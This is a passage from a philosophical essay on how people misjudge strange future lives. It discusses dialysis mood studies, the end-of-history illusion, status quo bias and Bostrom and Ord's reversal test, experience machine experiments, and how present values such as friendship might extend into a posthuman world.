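People can also misjudge lives that involve no new senses or emotions and that thousands of others already lead. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. A machine cleaned the patients' blood three times a week, for about three hours each time, and they had to follow a strict diet. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once in every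 90 minutes of the day, and they reported what mood they had been in just before each beep.

At the end of the week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how much time they would spend in each mood if they were that patient. The patients also imagined never having had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) | Patients | Healthy people |
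| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining the dialysis patient's life | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' measured mood was 0.13 points lower than the healthy group's, which could easily be due to chance. The healthy people expected dialysis to make their average mood negative, more than a point below what patients reported. A small real difference remains possible, because a study of this size would often miss a gap of less than about 0.23 points.

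Dialysis may still be worse than these figures suggest. Riis and colleagues measured mood, but note that people may also fear illness for what it does to meaning, achievement and identity. They can't rule out that patients have lowered their standards and call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubt this, because in other work the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings persisted on scales that leave little room for such a shift. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined and filled in a short questionnaire instead reported about the same average mood, 0.74.

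The psychologist Linda Levine and co-authors argued in 2012 that errors like this can also come partly from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose researchers ask a candidate how he would feel about losing an election, and after he loses they ask him how he feels in general. His forecast may look much too gloomy only because the two questions differ. Something similar may have happened in the dialysis study, since the healthy people made their estimates just after reading about dialysis, whereas the patients reported their mood when their computers beeped, which might be during lunch. But the patients read the same description, and their estimate of 0.63 was close to their measured mood. Reading about dialysis evidently doesn't make everybody gloomy, so the order and wording of the questions probably explain only a small part of the gap.

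The patients' own mistake shows that people can experience life before and after a change and still misjudge the difference, which makes their testimony less reliable. Most of the patients must have been healthy at some point, yet they thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. A posthuman who remembers being human might be just as wrong about human life.

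People may also misjudge how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked adults aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. They studied personality with 7,519 participants, basic values with 2,717, and preferences such as favourite food and best friend with 7,130. In each study, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older participants but didn't disappear.

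Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the result relies on people's memories of their past selves. Quoidbach and colleagues have a partial answer. They calculated how closely two sets of personality ratings agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.52 in a separate group of 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. In the researchers' own sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People's memories therefore seem about right on average, at least for personality.

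An objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg is harder to answer. As Berreby reports it, people who can't predict any specific change may still expect to change somehow. Suppose each of a man's five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. His best guess is that each one will stay the same, but he should expect two of the five to change. People ten years older will report two changes on average, so a researcher who compares their reports with guesses like his will infer an illusion even if nobody has one.

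The same reasoning applies to personality ratings. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less will predict no change and be wrong by one point either way. If *c* is her rating now and *X* is her rating in ten years, the change in her expected rating, |E(*X*) − *c*|, is never larger than the expected size of the change, E|*X* − *c*|. Comparing predictions with measured change doesn't remove this problem, because even well-judged predictions would show less change than actually occurs.

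Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people simply how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. Again, people predicted less change than others reported. This is decent evidence of a real bias, although the question is vague. But whether the bias is real hardly matters for judging a posthuman life, because a woman who knows that she will change but can't say how is not much better at planning for her future tastes than one who expects to stay the same.

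The researchers also asked participants what they would pay to see a favourite band in ten years' time, and found that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present preferences. Someone who designs a posthuman future around present tastes may be making the same mistake over a much longer period.

### Picturing distant things

Construal level theory, from social psychology, is one explanation of what goes wrong when people think about the far future. It holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things in detail. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it involves people unlike oneself, or because it will probably never happen. A posthuman civilisation in a million years is distant in all four ways.

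Hanson applied the theory to the future in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, posted on 26 November 2008, less than three weeks before Yudkowsky asked him about unlimited power. He quotes a *Science* article that describes the experiments. Participants tended to describe studying as "doing well in school" when it was distant and as "reading a textbook" when it was near. When a guest lecture was further off, its appeal depended more on how interesting it was and less on whether the time was convenient. Students were also more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later.

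Hanson infers that people will be too confident about the far future, rely too much on trends and grand values, and neglect variety and practical obstacles. He thinks they are primed to expect a worldwide struggle over those values and to overlook the possibility of trillions of "quirky future creatures" who mostly get along and enjoy simple daily pleasures. In a 2022 post, he added that people also think abstractly about their most general values, which makes those values hard to compare. His example was the difficulty of imagining a concrete and attractive utopia.

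This fits Carlsmith's sublime visions well, since they have hardly any detail. But applying results about a guest lecture to life a million years from now is a large extrapolation, and Hanson himself notes that a biased picture can still be true. His alternative also goes beyond the experiments, which give some reason to expect more detail and variety in distant lives than people usually picture, but no reason to think that those creatures will be "not fundamentally that different from us".

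Adding detail doesn't reliably fix the problem either. If Nagel is right that imagination draws on experience, someone who tries to picture a posthuman's morning will probably fill it with familiar things like coffee and a commute. Her picture will be much more vivid but may still be wrong about everything that makes the life posthuman. Adding detail is most useful for futures in which people stay much as they are, because her own experience is then relevant.

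### From changed circumstances to changed minds

Dialysis changes a person's weekly routine but not the range of emotions she can feel. Riis and colleagues connect their result with a theory that people return to a baseline mood after good or bad events. If so, the result should carry over reasonably well to futures in which only the circumstances are strange. A man who lived to 300 in good health with an ordinary human mind would probably feel less different from us than we expect. He might soon get used to living on Mars, and also to never having to work.

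We can infer much less about a posthuman with new emotions. Human brains now adapt to their circumstances, but anyone who could redesign emotions might also be able to raise a mind's baseline mood or prevent it from adapting. Healthy people are too pessimistic about life on dialysis, but nobody knows whether they would be too pessimistic or too optimistic about life with a redesigned mind. So it would be a mistake to assume that every frightening forecast about posthuman life is too pessimistic.

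The findings about ageing are also hard to extend. If agreement between personality tests falls to 0.52 after one decade, we can't raise that figure to the power of 10 and conclude that agreement falls to about 0.001 after a century, leaving a person of 130 with almost nothing in common with herself at 30. Older people report less change than younger ones, and some of the disagreement between two tests is measurement error, which doesn't build up over time. Even a correct calculation would measure only how far people drift within the normal range of human personalities, not what happens to someone who receives an emotion outside that range.

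Cochlear implants would be a closer test than dialysis or ageing. Researchers could ask adults who have been deaf from birth to forecast their mood and friendships with an implant, then measure both for several years using the same questions. If the forecasts were accurate, not knowing what an experience is like would matter less in practice than Paul's argument suggests. To reproduce the position of the first posthuman, though, the researchers would have to find participants who had never heard from anyone with an implant.

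## Whether unease counts against a strange future

People often recoil from an unfamiliar way of life before they can say what is wrong with it. Researchers could compare people's reactions to the idea of life on dialysis with the moods of patients. Nobody can make that comparison for a posthuman society, so anyone who feels uneasy about one has to decide how much weight the feeling deserves.

### A better world that shocks its visitors

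In *Eutopia is Scary*, posted on 12 January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a good future would disturb people from the present because it is better. His main example is Benjamin Franklin visiting the twenty-first century, and he has a similar reaction when he looks back at the past. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment. He finds films from the 1940s and 1950s more alien than recent films set centuries in the future, presumably because the characters in the recent films share his morals.

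Visitors from the past would disapprove of us too, even if our disapproval of the past only shows how bad it was. A husband from 1950 might be appalled to learn that his wife could have him arrested for slapping her, and call that a decline.

The Franklin example has limits, though. Yudkowsky imagines someone who arrives without time to adapt, but people who live through the same changes year by year may hardly notice them. Also, the people who judge that life has improved since Franklin's day are alive now, and people in a society whose morals had got worse would probably approve of those morals too. So we can't use the example to estimate how often shocking changes are good.

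Yudkowsky also tried to invent a world like this for a story. He wanted it to be better than the present but to leave him as out of place as Franklin would be here, so he didn't give it a hidden flaw or a sinister government. Instead, he added every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. For example, this society has got rid of textbooks, and talking about science in public is as rude as telling someone how a film ends. Yudkowsky found this hard to accept because he loved the idea of science as the public knowledge of humankind. He later commented that the policy was meant to spread science more effectively by hiding the textbooks, making open discussion taboo, and surrounding the knowledge with trial and ritual.

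The result appealed to him more than his serious proposals, which he had designed to look sober and safe, with everything voluntary and clear ways to leave. He started to think that textbooks might take the fun out of science, and he warmed to competition between people, which he had previously rejected as zero-sum. This is only weak evidence that such a world would be good, since an author can be captivated by his own vision. But thinking about the idea removed part of his unease without giving him any new facts, so that part probably wasn't a response to a real defect.

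Hiding textbooks has some appeal, because working out why the sky is blue is more exciting than reading the answer. One commenter recalled that mathematicians once kept methods such as the general solution to the cubic equation secret and used them to challenge each other. But a doctor whose patient has swallowed antifreeze needs to look up the antidote quickly, so anyone who proposes hiding textbooks has to explain how such patients would be treated.

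Yudkowsky's next post, *Building Weirdtopia*, turns the exercise into a method. Utopias and dystopias both confirm the morals their author started with, because the author would love to live in one and hate to live in the other. He suggests writing down a third world, a "weirdtopia", which is strange but arguably better than the utopia. In his utopia for science, everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and crowds treat great scientists like rock stars. In the dystopia, people find science boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, science is secret. A stranger may know only the basics, but she discovered them herself after a fearsome initiation, and she can't discuss them with anyone.

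He left readers to fill in the weirdtopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind. One reader proposed choosing a president at random every year without telling the person. Officials would follow the president around and write down anything that sounded like a decree, and it would become law after the term ended if the constitution allowed it. Many of these laws would start as offhand remarks, and someone who complains that leaf blowers should be banned probably hasn't thought about gardeners. The proposal is certainly strange, but the reader gave no reason to think that the country would be better governed, apart from a remark that it couldn't be worse than the current system.

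Yudkowsky writes in *Eutopia is Scary* that the vast majority of possible changes make things worse, and that very few discomforts come from things getting better. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. *Building Weirdtopia* adds that some of our moral sensibilities are correct, and that originality is a goal of literature, not of science.

### How much unease can tell us

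As with disappointing descriptions, unease counts against a future only to the extent that bad futures cause it more often than good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of very strange worlds are better than ours. Suppose also that people feel uneasy about 90% of the better ones and 95% of the worse ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a world is better, given that it makes people uneasy, is

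(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.047.

So unease lowers the chance only slightly, from 5% to about 4.7%. Almost every very strange world makes people uneasy, so the feeling barely helps them tell the good ones from the bad.

Unease about a familiar reform can be much stronger evidence than unease about a strange future. Suppose a town is considering starting school an hour later, and the change has a 50% chance of being an improvement. Parents know a lot about school mornings, so they might feel uneasy about only 20% of good reforms of this kind but 80% of bad ones. Their unease should then lower the chance that the change is an improvement from 50% to 20%.

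Shock would be a very poor argument for a proposal even if nearly all better worlds were frightening, as a literal reading of the title *Eutopia is Scary* might suggest. If people felt uneasy about 99% of the better strange worlds and 95% of the worse ones, their unease would raise the chance that a strange world is better from 5% to only about 5.2%.

All these results for strange worlds stay close to 5% because the calculation started there. A person who learns to ignore her unease should therefore still expect a randomly chosen strange world to be worse than ours. She would need some other reason to want a particular one, such as an account of how its inhabitants live and why they stay.

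Specific objections, like the one to the taboo on thanks in *Walden Two*, are more informative than a general feeling of unease. Suppose people who think carefully about a world can name somebody it seriously harms in 60% of the worse strange worlds, but only 10% of the better ones. Naming a victim then lowers the chance that the world is better from 5% to less than 1%. Unlike Yudkowsky's initial revulsion, the patient who swallowed antifreeze is this kind of evidence against hidden textbooks. It therefore makes sense for people who feel uneasy to look for the cause. If they find nothing, that is slight evidence in the world's favour, though the description may just have left out the victims.

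This may also be a better response to the "alien" feeling that Karnofsky noticed in descriptions of utopias. A reader can ask which missing thing bothers her and whether the inhabitants would miss it too.

### Testing for status quo bias

Part of the unease may come from status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. They describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The groups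 may have differed in other ways, but Bostrom and Ord say that further experiments have ruled out many of the explanations other than bias for results like this.

They propose a test for the same bias in people's judgments about changing human beings. They mostly apply it to intelligence, but it works much the same way for lifespan. Suppose people stay healthy until 80, and a safe treatment would extend this to 90.

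1. A woman thinks that living to 90 would make things worse overall, because people would get bored and the old would keep the best jobs.
2. Somebody asks her about a change in the opposite direction. She thinks that living only to 70 would also make things worse.
3. Taken together, her answers imply that 80 is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the nearby values on both sides.
4. Most values of most quantities aren't local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present lifespan happened to be one. She should therefore explain why it is.
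5. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect that she prefers 80 because it is what people have now.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to taking this test in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The Council worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether longevity had already increased too far. It said it wouldn't favour reversing the increase, but that it didn't consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to argue for that view.

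Some opponents of change pass the test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. Bostrom and Ord note that he also seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have today, so he isn't treating the present amount as ideal. Someone who opposes hiding textbooks could also pass by saying that scientific knowledge should be easier to get than it is now.

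People can also pass the test by wanting a moderate change but not an extreme one. A man who prefers a lifespan of 80 years to one of 20 or 1,000 may still think 150 would be better than 80. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. This limitation matters a lot for posthuman futures, which mostly involve very large changes. The test is a good challenge to someone who refuses ten extra years of life, but a much weaker one to someone who refuses nine hundred.

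The reversal test also needs a quantity that can go up or down. A society with new emotions, no textbooks and no marriage differs from ours in many ways at once and has no obvious opposite. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

### Reversing the change twice

Bostrom and Ord's stronger version, the double reversal test, adds a hypothetical natural threat. In their main example, a poison in the water supply damages people's brains, and the lifespan version works the same way.

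1. Pollution that nobody can remove is about to shorten healthy life from 80 years to 70. A safe treatment that permanently slows ageing would add ten years and keep it at 80. Most people would want everyone to have the treatment.
2. Decades later, the pollution starts to clear. If nobody does anything, people will now stay healthy until 90, because the treatment still works. Should they take up heavy smoking to bring the figure back down to 80?
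3. Almost everybody would say no. But then they accept a world in which people have had the treatment, there is no pollution, and healthy life lasts for 90 years.
4. They could have reached that world without any pollution by using the treatment at the start. So they have a strong reason to think that using it would be good now.

This version deals with some excuses that the simple test allows. Suppose someone opposes longer lives because pensions would run out. Pensions would also run out if people lived longer because the pollution cleared, yet she refuses to recommend smoking to shorten their lives again. This suggests that she doesn't think the pension problem outweighs ten years of health.

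The smoking example makes the question too easy because smoking is also unpleasant and harmful in other ways. A fairer example is a painless pill whose only effect is to take away the last ten healthy years of life. Many people would still refuse to give it to everyone, perhaps because they think it is wrong to shorten people's lives even if shorter lives would be better for society. Bostrom and Ord set such moral constraints aside and ask only about consequences. If someone can't separate the constraints from the consequences, her answer may be weak evidence about whether a lifespan of 90 years is better than one of 80.

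Status quo bias might also affect the answers to both questions. While the pollution threatens, people may want the treatment because it keeps lifespan the same. When the pollution clears, they may refuse the pill because letting things happen feels like the default. Bostrom and Ord deliberately combine these two ideas of the status quo to show that the answers conflict with the original opposition to longer lives. Someone could resolve the conflict without contradiction by deciding that everybody should take the pill after all, but that is uncomfortable to recommend, so the argument is still a considerable challenge to people who reject a modest extension.

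### Good reasons to leave things alone

One of several defences Bostrom and Ord discuss for keeping a trait as it is is that evolution has already adjusted it. The ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably close to a local optimum, because people with a much larger or smaller ratio would have been less likely to survive. This defence works only if the trait does the same job as in the Stone Age, its costs haven't changed, evolution had time to optimize it, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. Lifespan fails the last condition badly, because people who have raised their children can still enjoy gardening or learning the cello, but natural selection does little to keep them healthy enough to do so.

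The disruption and expense of switching can justify keeping something that isn't the best. The metric system is better than the American one, but switching might not be worth it. Longer lives would similarly disrupt pensions, promotions and inheritance, and some couples might want to reconsider a promise to stay together until death. Bostrom and Ord point out that people go through such a transition once, while the benefits of an enhancement are permanent. The transition can still outweigh a small benefit. They imagine making everybody four inches taller, which would leave people with clothes, vehicles and doorways that are too small, and no obvious gain.

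Risk is a harder problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change has a 95% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 5% chance of a loss worth 300. Its expected value is −5.5, so people should reject it even though it will probably go well. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change may bring unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms. They give the example of a tribe of early human relatives debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Like Bostrom's apes, who couldn't have listed novels, the tribe couldn't have foreseen some of the benefits. They also argue that greater intelligence would help people deal with dangers such as pandemics.

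The reply is fair, but it only shows that the unknown outcomes could be good. It also matters whether people can stop or reverse a change. If a treatment extended healthy life by a year every decade, a society that ran into serious trouble when healthy life reached 85 could stop offering it. If somebody changed everyone's emotions at once and the change removed the wish to reverse it, there might be nobody willing to do so. A cautious person could therefore accept the extra years and refuse the new emotions without being biased.

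### Leaving the experience machine

Psychologists and philosophers have looked for status quo bias in reactions to a much stranger life. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user might think she was writing a great novel while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Many philosophers have concluded that people value contact with reality for its own sake, and that hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, is therefore wrong.

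De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He told undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions. The figure for another version comes from the endnotes of Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*

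| What people learned about their real life | Share who would leave the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | about 41% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to giving up the life they have known, whether virtual or real. He defends much the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion.

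The results don't support the view that people care only about keeping what they have. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13% chose reality in the reversed experiment, but in that version real life meant prison, which people have excellent reasons to avoid. When they knew nothing about their real life, about half gave up everything familiar to return to it, which would be surprising if they cared only about keeping what they had. Each group also had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is probably one student.

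Weijers tried to remove status quo bias instead of reversing it. In his version, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is clearly his status quo. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 54.5% of 82 participants said Boris should choose the machine. When Weijers gave 79 participants Nozick's original version, only 16% chose to plug in.

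That is a large difference, but Weijers changed several things at once. For example, participants were choosing for a stranger, and they read that the machine allowed for grief and struggle as well as pleasure. A comparison from an earlier round in 2011 better isolates the effect of the status quo. In that round, 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended the machine when Boris had divided his life between the machine and reality, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when a stranger had received an offer to plug in. This suggests status quo bias may explain about a third of the larger difference, although the 12-point gap is borderline statistically significant.

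Some participants may also have rejected the thought experiment itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as a worry that it wouldn't work properly. People reading about a utopia could easily do the same. If they don't believe that everybody there is free and happy, they may reject a different society from the one described.

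Rowland removed the difference in pleasure by telling 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of them said he should choose the real one. Participants had no option to say that the lives were equally good, which critics consider a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 indicated that the choice made no difference.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) have a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally happy but only one has contact with reality, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose that one, because they give up no happiness by doing so. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much happiness for it. Taken together, the studies suggest that the reluctance to plug in probably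 comes partly from status quo bias and partly from some concern for reality.

### Reasons to stay attached

People in the experience machine studies may also refuse to leave because they love someone they would have to leave behind, which is different from bias. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar point about an experiment in which about 90% of students who had just received a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other. The students may have become fond of their gifts, which Bostrom and Ord say needn't be irrational. They add that fondness doesn't settle ethical questions, where people should judge which outcome is better and not just report what they like.

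The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a stronger view, that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Suppose a town has an old square worth 100, and an architect could replace it with one worth 110. If destroying the old square counts as a loss of 20 in itself, the town should keep it. If the new square would be worth 150, the town should build it, because the gain outweighs that loss. Cohen's view also applies only to things worth having, so it gives no reason to keep malaria.

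Cohen's view offers an answer to the reversal test. Let *v*(*x*) be how good a trait would be at level *x*, ignoring attachment, and let *x*₀ be its present level. If every unit of change in either direction destroys something worth *k*, the overall value of moving to *x* is *v*(*x*) − *k*|*x* − *x*₀|. The present level is then a local optimum if any small change would improve *v* by less than *k* per unit. It is not a coincidence that the optimum falls at the present level, because what people value has developed around that level.

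The answer works better for some changes than for others. Ten extra years of health would leave most friendships, songs and cities as they are, so *k* should be small. Replacing human emotions with new ones might end kinds of friendship that have existed for thousands of years. Attachment also gives the strongest reasons to people who already have the valuable things. Somebody born in 3000 may love a different square, and it isn't obvious that her life would be worse because ours is gone.

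Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, argues that some experiences are worth having for a human even if they would be worth little to a being with a very different mind. For example, a posthuman who sees every line of play in chess at once can't enjoy a close game, and might not regret it. A human can reasonably want to remain someone who finds chess hard, while admitting that the posthuman has more worthwhile things to do.

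Bostrom and Ord offer a comparison that challenges Agar's view. Children change profoundly as their minds grow, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. A six-year-old boy may be horrified to hear that he will stop playing with toy trains and start caring about mortgages, but that isn't a reason to stop him from growing up. Someone who agrees with Agar could reply that adults remember being children and can vouch for the change, whereas nobody can yet vouch for a posthuman life. She could also say that growing up is normal human development, but that reply would need more support because it assumes that the normal course is the right one, which the reversal test calls into question.

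### Telling attachment from bias

Attachment and status quo bias are hard to tell apart because both make people prefer what they have. If the town had built the other square first, Cohen's reasoning would have supported keeping that one. So showing that people's preferences change with their starting point isn't enough to tell them apart.

Asking whether people had anything to be attached to helps distinguish bias from attachment. The Californians with unreliable electricity presumably didn't love their power cuts. Bostrom and Ord also describe an experiment in which people decided how to invest an imaginary inheritance. An investment became much more popular when the story said that a good part of the money was already in it, although the participants had never owned it and changing it would have cost almost nothing. Bias explains both results much better than attachment does. When someone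 wants to keep a friend of thirty years, attachment is at least as good an explanation as bias, and the attachment should be stronger than to a friend of three weeks.

A more direct test changes only what the person would lose. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said yes. He told a separate group of 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so contact with them would end whatever they chose. Of this group, 68% said yes. It looks as if many people refused in order to stay with the real people in their lives, and didn't consider improved copies an adequate replacement.

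Another possible explanation is that people infer the machine is good when everyone they trust has plugged in, much as the person in Paul's vampire story might be impressed by their friends' enthusiasm. A better study would add a group whose family and friends had died or moved away for reasons unrelated to the machine. Attachment would be the more likely explanation if this group were about as willing to plug in, but if they were much less willing, the other participants had probably taken their friends' choice as a recommendation.

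To distinguish attachment from status quo bias, it is more useful to change the proposal than to ask the person to choose for a stranger, which may weaken both. Suppose a man says he objects to a future with new emotions because he values the kind of grief people feel for their parents. A designer could offer a version in which people keep that grief and also gain the new emotions. If this satisfies him, his objection was about grief. If he is just as uneasy as before and can't name anything else that would be lost, status quo bias becomes more likely. But he might have noticed a problem he can't yet put into words, which would be a good reason to let a few volunteers try the new emotions first.

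## Extending present values: allies, love and shared emotion

Volunteers who try a new emotion can report back, but somebody has to decide which emotions are worth trying. One way to decide is to extrapolate, inferring what would be good in unfamiliar conditions from what people value in familiar ones. Carlsmith recommends "extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments", and his favourite example is an essay by Bostrom.

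### From best moments to better minds

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as one of the reader's possible future selves, who asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, such as falling in love, a triumph shared with true friends, or a conversation on a terrace at night. People in such a moment may feel that they have just woken up, but an hour later they are back in their routine and the feeling has gone. The future self wants the reader to keep the memory as a sign of how good life could be.

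Carlsmith's inference goes roughly like this:

1. Some moments in human lives are much better than ordinary ones.
2. They are better because of what happens in people's brains and bodies, which moves further in some direction that people care about.
3. Other physical systems could move much further in that direction.
4. Moving further would keep making life better.
5. So life could become much better than the best moments anyone has had.

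Few people would deny that some moments are much better than others, but the evidence about the very best ones is poor. Carlsmith and Bostrom both say that people forget what these moments were like. Carlsmith is wise not to claim that they give anyone special insight, since a drug can produce a feeling of deep insight about something trivial.

Carlsmith argues that minds could go further than ours, noting that a human brain uses about 20 watts and that its signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second. Small changes in brain chemistry already alter people's moods dramatically, and differences in brain size and structure separate ants from mice and monkeys from humans. This is good evidence that minds could do much more than ours can, but weaker evidence that they could feel much better. A woman can do far more than her dog, for example, but it isn't obvious that her best moments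 feel better than what the dog feels when she comes home.

The fourth premise is the one Carlsmith himself doubts, because human values may be too limited to extend to minds so far beyond ours. A future mind might have an experience a thousand times as intense as anyone's wedding day, and people might have no reason to prefer it to one ten times as intense. He is still inclined to think that people who really understood a very good future would recognise it, as someone who has felt the heat of an ember would recognise a bonfire. Bostrom's future self similarly promises that anyone who visited for a day would call the place home. Neither writer gives much evidence, and visitors might call it home because the day had changed them, as becoming a vampire changes people in Paul's example.

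The letter also limits what we can learn from a best moment. "What I have is not more of what you have," the future self says, and compares the reader's best moment to the word "sun" written in yellow ink. On this view, good memories are enough to start people in the right direction, but not enough for them to know what the life they are heading toward would be like.

Even the direction in which to extend a present value can be unclear. Someone who enjoyed her wedding could want it to last longer, happen more often or feel more intense. A wedding every Saturday would soon become tiring, but a marriage that stayed as affectionate as it was on the first day sounds much better. She has to know what was good about the wedding to extend it sensibly.

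### Finding the part to extend

Neither Carlsmith nor Bostrom gives a procedure for extending a particular value. The following is a reconstruction of how one could work:

1. Pick something people value now.
2. Ask what the value responds to.
3. Remove the conditions that the future might remove, such as danger and need.
4. Ask what reason people would still have to value the thing.
5. Extend the part that this reason supports.
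6. Check what the extension does to everything else people value.

Candles are an easy example. People used to burn them mainly to see, and electric light removed that need. Candles are still popular at dinners and birthdays because people like how they look. Someone in 1850 could have predicted this by following these steps, but might have predicted much larger candles if they had skipped the middle ones.

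The second step is easy to get wrong, because the reason a value arose can differ from what the value responds to now. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, a dialogue about how natural selection could have produced love, Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to like flowers because healthy flowers are a sign of fertile land, where there is probably food. This is speculative, but even if it's true, people with full fridges still buy flowers, so their enjoyment doesn't depend on needing food. Similarly, mothers may have evolved to love their children because the children share their genes, but adoptive mothers love their children too.

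### Allies when nobody needs protection

The dialogue explains friendship between unrelated people by mutual advantage. Hunter-gatherers often faced what game theorists call an iterated prisoner's dilemma. On any single occasion, each person does better by refusing to help, but both do better if they help each other every time than if neither ever helps.

Suppose that helping costs *c* and is worth *b* to the person who receives it. After each round, there is a chance *w* of another one, and each person stops helping for good if the other refuses. Two people who always help each other can each expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. Someone who refuses at the start gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays if

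*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If a piece of meat is worth three times as much to a hungry neighbour as to its owner, sharing it benefits the owner as long as there is at least a one in three chance that the two will have another chance to share.

Now suppose that everybody owns a machine that supplies food, medicine and protection. Help from a neighbour is then worth very little, and once *b* falls below *c*, helping is not worthwhile however likely the two are to meet again. If friendship were only an exchange of help, people would then have no reason for it.

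People sometimes die for their friends, which is a poor exchange if friends are only useful allies. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to distinguish those who care about them from those who merely find them useful, and don't become true friends with the second group. Someone with many true friends is also much more formidable than someone with many fair-weather allies. So natural selection may have favoured people who cared about their friends for their friends' own sake, because this made them better allies. People who care in this way won't necessarily stop when the danger that made allies useful has passed.

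People like their friends for many things besides help, such as company, jokes, a shared past, and the relief of not having to explain themselves. These don't depend on danger or poverty. Many people protected by police and pensions have friends who have never rescued them, and they don't value those friends any less.

Readiness to help is a harder case. Suppose a man learns that his oldest friend wouldn't have driven him to hospital in the middle of the night. He would probably be hurt, even if he has never needed the ride. So he values his friend's readiness as well as the help itself, and readiness can exist in a world where nobody has to use it.

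When somebody is in trouble, true friends turn up and fair-weather friends make excuses. In a world where nobody is ever in trouble, the two might behave the same way for 500 years, so people would need other ways to tell them apart. Time and honesty might be enough, since a friend could still miss a party to sit through a dull recital, or admit that your novel is bad.

Danger also brings people together in the first place. Karnofsky seems right that people become friends by struggling together, but the struggle needn't be for survival, since climbers and amateur orchestras seek out difficulty. It is less clear whether a difficulty people choose can produce a bond as strong as the one between soldiers, because a climber can usually go home. Losing that bond might be a real drawback of ending war, though war is obviously still worth ending.

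Once people no longer need their allies, they still have company and a shared past to extend. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the long-term future, imagines friendships that last for astronomical lengths of time, in which friends can part knowing that the separation is temporary. This sounds good for the friends, but a 25-year-old would find it hard to join a group with 800 years of shared history. The last step should catch effects like this. Loyalty needs even more care, because alliances are often against somebody, and extending loyalty alone might strengthen factions.

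### Traits of one person and of two

Ngo complains that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, usually describe a better future by listing individual traits such as happiness, longevity and intelligence. Yet most people say that their relationships are what make their lives meaningful. Utopian novels such as *Walden Two* reorganise society but mostly ignore how technology could change the people in it.

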